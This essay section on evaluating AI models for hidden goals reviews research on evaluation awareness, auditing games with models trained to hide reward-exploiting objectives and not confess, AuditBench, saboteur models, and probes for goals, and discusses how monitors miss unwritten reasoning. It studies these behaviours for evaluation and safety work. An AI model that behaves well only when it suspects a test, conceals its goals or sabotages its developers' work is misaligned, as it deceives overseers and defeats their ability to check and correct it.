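Current models recognise many tests. Forkast, a news site, reports that Apollo Research found evaluation awareness in 41.1 per cent of GPT-6 Astra's samples at a high level of reasoning. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, gives a rate of about 29 per cent, based on the model's internal activity. The figures come from different models and methods, so they don't show which model is more aware.

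What a model writes about being tested is an incomplete measure of its awareness of being tested. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 mentions that it may be in a test significantly more often than earlier models did. But *Claude Fable 5*, a copy of another Anthropic system card from 2026, describes this awareness in Fable 5's sister model, Mythos 5, as significant and "not always verbalized". *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that the card underestimates the model's evaluation awareness, partly because monitors that read a model's written reasoning miss whatever it does not write down. According to *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026), evaluation awareness increases predictably with model size in several model families.

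Suppose a model with a bad goal recognises 41 per cent of tests and passes all of them, but fails 0.5 per cent of the rest. Then 1,000 passes multiply the odds for the good goal by about 19, compared with 150 if the model recognised no tests. This assumes that the recognised tests are no more revealing than the others. If the model recognises exactly the tests it would otherwise fail, the passes don't change the odds.

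A model can recognise a test without behaving differently because of it. To check whether recognition makes a difference, researchers at Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns associated with awareness of being tested in Claude Opus 4.6. The blogger thezvi's post *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes their finding of modest increases in some kinds of misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions. One explanation is that the model behaves worse when it thinks a situation is real. Another, which Anthropic also considers, is that reasoning about whether a situation is a test helps the model spot misuse, so suppressing that reasoning makes it easier to fool. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. It also reduced what the model wrote about being tested more than it reduced unwritten awareness, so a stronger intervention might have had a larger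 effect.

According to the summary of the Mythos Preview findings, suppressing the model's awareness of being tested similarly increased cooperation with misuse but had little effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation. Even then, the model misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without the intervention. If the method really suppressed awareness, these results make it less likely that awareness explains most of the good behaviour in tests.

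### Models with planted goals

To judge how much evidence a clean audit provides, an evaluator needs to know how often audits find a bad goal when there is one. Marks and colleagues (2025) studied this with an auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. One group trained a model to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers and not to reveal that it was doing so. Four other teams, who did not know the objective, then tried to find it.

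Three of the four teams succeeded. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that their success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and that the team without access failed. Four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate, but the result suggests that evaluators can use training history to distinguish between hypotheses when talking to the model isn't enough.

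People can't play the same game twice, because they learn the answer, so later researchers used AI auditors. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent with tools for chatting with the model, searching its training data and examining its internal activity solved the Marks game in 13 per cent of runs. It tended to fixate on its early ideas. Combining the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42 per cent. Searching the training data and examining the model's internal activity were again crucial to winning. The researchers had developed the agent on this same game, so it may do worse on others.

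Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a wider test, *AuditBench*, with 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring one country's interests. They trained some models on documents describing the behaviour and others on examples of it, then trained all of them not to confess. An AI auditor investigated each model and named ten candidate behaviours. It succeeded if any of the ten was right.

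With chat alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool, which used another model to write many varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58 per cent. The target's training mattered about as much. Averaged over all tools, success ranged from 51.3 per cent on the easiest group of models to 22.2 per cent on the hardest, where no tool improved on chat by more than about two percentage points.

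These rates limit the value of a clean audit. If an audit would find a bad goal with probability $d$, a clean result multiplies the odds for the good goal by at most $1/(1-d)$, and by less if the audit sometimes raises false alarms.

| Audit | Success rate | A clean result multiplies the odds by at most |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's agent, single run | 13% | 1.1 |
| Anthropic's agents, findings combined | 42% | 1.7 |
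| AuditBench, chat only | 35.5% | 1.6 |
| AuditBench, best tool | 58% | 2.4 |
| AuditBench, hardest models, average over tools | 22.2% | 1.3 |

Repeating the audit is of limited help because an auditor that misses a behaviour once is likely to miss it again. False alarms are also a concern. When researchers altered a model's internal activity to make it more honest, the model often confessed to misbehaviour it had not engaged in, and the auditor's success rate fell to 22.3 per cent. Every AuditBench model has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often the auditor would suspect a harmless model.

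These rates may not apply to a new model. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training may leave clearer traces than a goal that develops gradually, which would make their models too easy to audit. But some planted behaviours may be too weak to find. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 AuditBench models against a standard, set in advance, for clearly showing their planted behaviour, and only 7 met it. The paper's own method worked on all 7, but these were the models with the most obvious behaviour.

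In *How to train your model organism* (2026), auditors looked for biases planted in medical models. They found biases about race most often, followed by gender and then age. The more often a model mentioned its bias in its written reasoning, the more often auditors without access to its internals found the bias, with a correlation of 0.79. A model that doesn't mention its goal in its reasoning is therefore likely to be harder to catch than these averages suggest.

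Audits do better against models that don't try to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave a human auditor and an AI assistant five models, three of which the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic's work. The auditor identified all five correctly in two hours and was over 97 per cent confident about each saboteur. Tossing a coin for each model would get all five right one time in 32. The AI assistant's own summary exposed only one of the three saboteurs, because averaging over thousands of transcripts obscured clear examples of sabotage.

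The automated scores would have been enough if the harmless models had behaved as well as Anthropic's released model, Sonnet 4.5. An evaluator can therefore use earlier models to learn how a harmless model normally behaves. Earlier models can also inform the evaluator's prior, but not if all he knows is that they passed the same tests, since models with a hidden goal would have passed too. Their behaviour in real use is better evidence, although a more capable model may not resemble them.

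### Looking for goals inside a model

Santos-Grueiro recommends looking at a model's internal activity, which may differ between two hypotheses even when the behaviour is the same. He does not claim that current tools for doing this can guarantee anything. Such tools sometimes helped a lot in AuditBench. The auditor found a hidden bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs by chatting with one group of models, and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activity down into features that people can interpret. But these tools did worse overall than the best methods that only use prompts.

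Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, are more pessimistic. They trained up to 1,000 very small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained a probe, a second program, to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The probe did no better than chance. They conclude that so many different sets of weights can implement the same goal that those weights share no common pattern.

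The experiment supports a narrower conclusion. The networks were linear, the tasks were artificial, and sorting points into two groups is hardly the kind of goal that matters to an evaluator. The probes were given only raw weights, whereas most interpretability tools examine a network's activity as it processes an input. Rajcic and Søgaard also acknowledge that their probes' inductive bias may explain the failure, though simple and more flexible probes gave the same result.

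Their conceptual objection is harder to answer. A mouse that runs towards cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or anything yellow, and no list of such goals is complete. They conclude that no one can objectively measure whether a system is directed at a goal, and propose watching agents in realistic simulations instead. An evaluator can accept much of this and still use goal hypotheses, because he needs to distinguish "any cheese" from "anything yellow" only if the two hypotheses predict different behaviour in real use. A simulation can then distinguish them only if the model behaves in it as it would in real use.

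### What an evaluator should report

Evaluators should state their prior, and their reasons for it, before they run the tests. Other people can then examine a claim such as "We give a 5 per cent probability to a hidden harmful goal, because an earlier model trained in a similar way had one." If the evaluators give no prior, a reader who sees "1,000 tests, no failures" will supply one without noticing.

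The evaluator should also show how much his conclusion depends on the prior and on the slip rate. He could report the highest prior probability of a bad goal that would still allow release. Suppose the developer requires the probability of a bad goal after testing to be at most 0.1 per cent. If the model passes 1,000 tests and the slip rate is 0.5 per cent, anyone whose prior is below about 13 per cent can accept the model. With a slip rate of 0.1 per cent, the limit is about 0.27 per cent. Readers who disagree about the prior can then see whether their disagreement affects the decision. If the conclusion changes over the range of reasonable priors, the evaluator should say that the tests have not settled the question.

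Finally, he should prefer tests for which the hypotheses predict different results. Suppose a model with a bad goal would fail some test in 90 per cent of runs, and a harmless model in 1 per cent. One pass multiplies the odds for the good goal by 9.9, and three independent passes by about 970, which is more than 1,000 passes achieve at a slip rate of 0.5 per cent. Moving the coin was such a test in the video game where agents had learned to run right instead of getting the coin. Such a test is harder to design for a model that may be hiding its goal, because the hypotheses predict different results only if the model takes the situation to be real.
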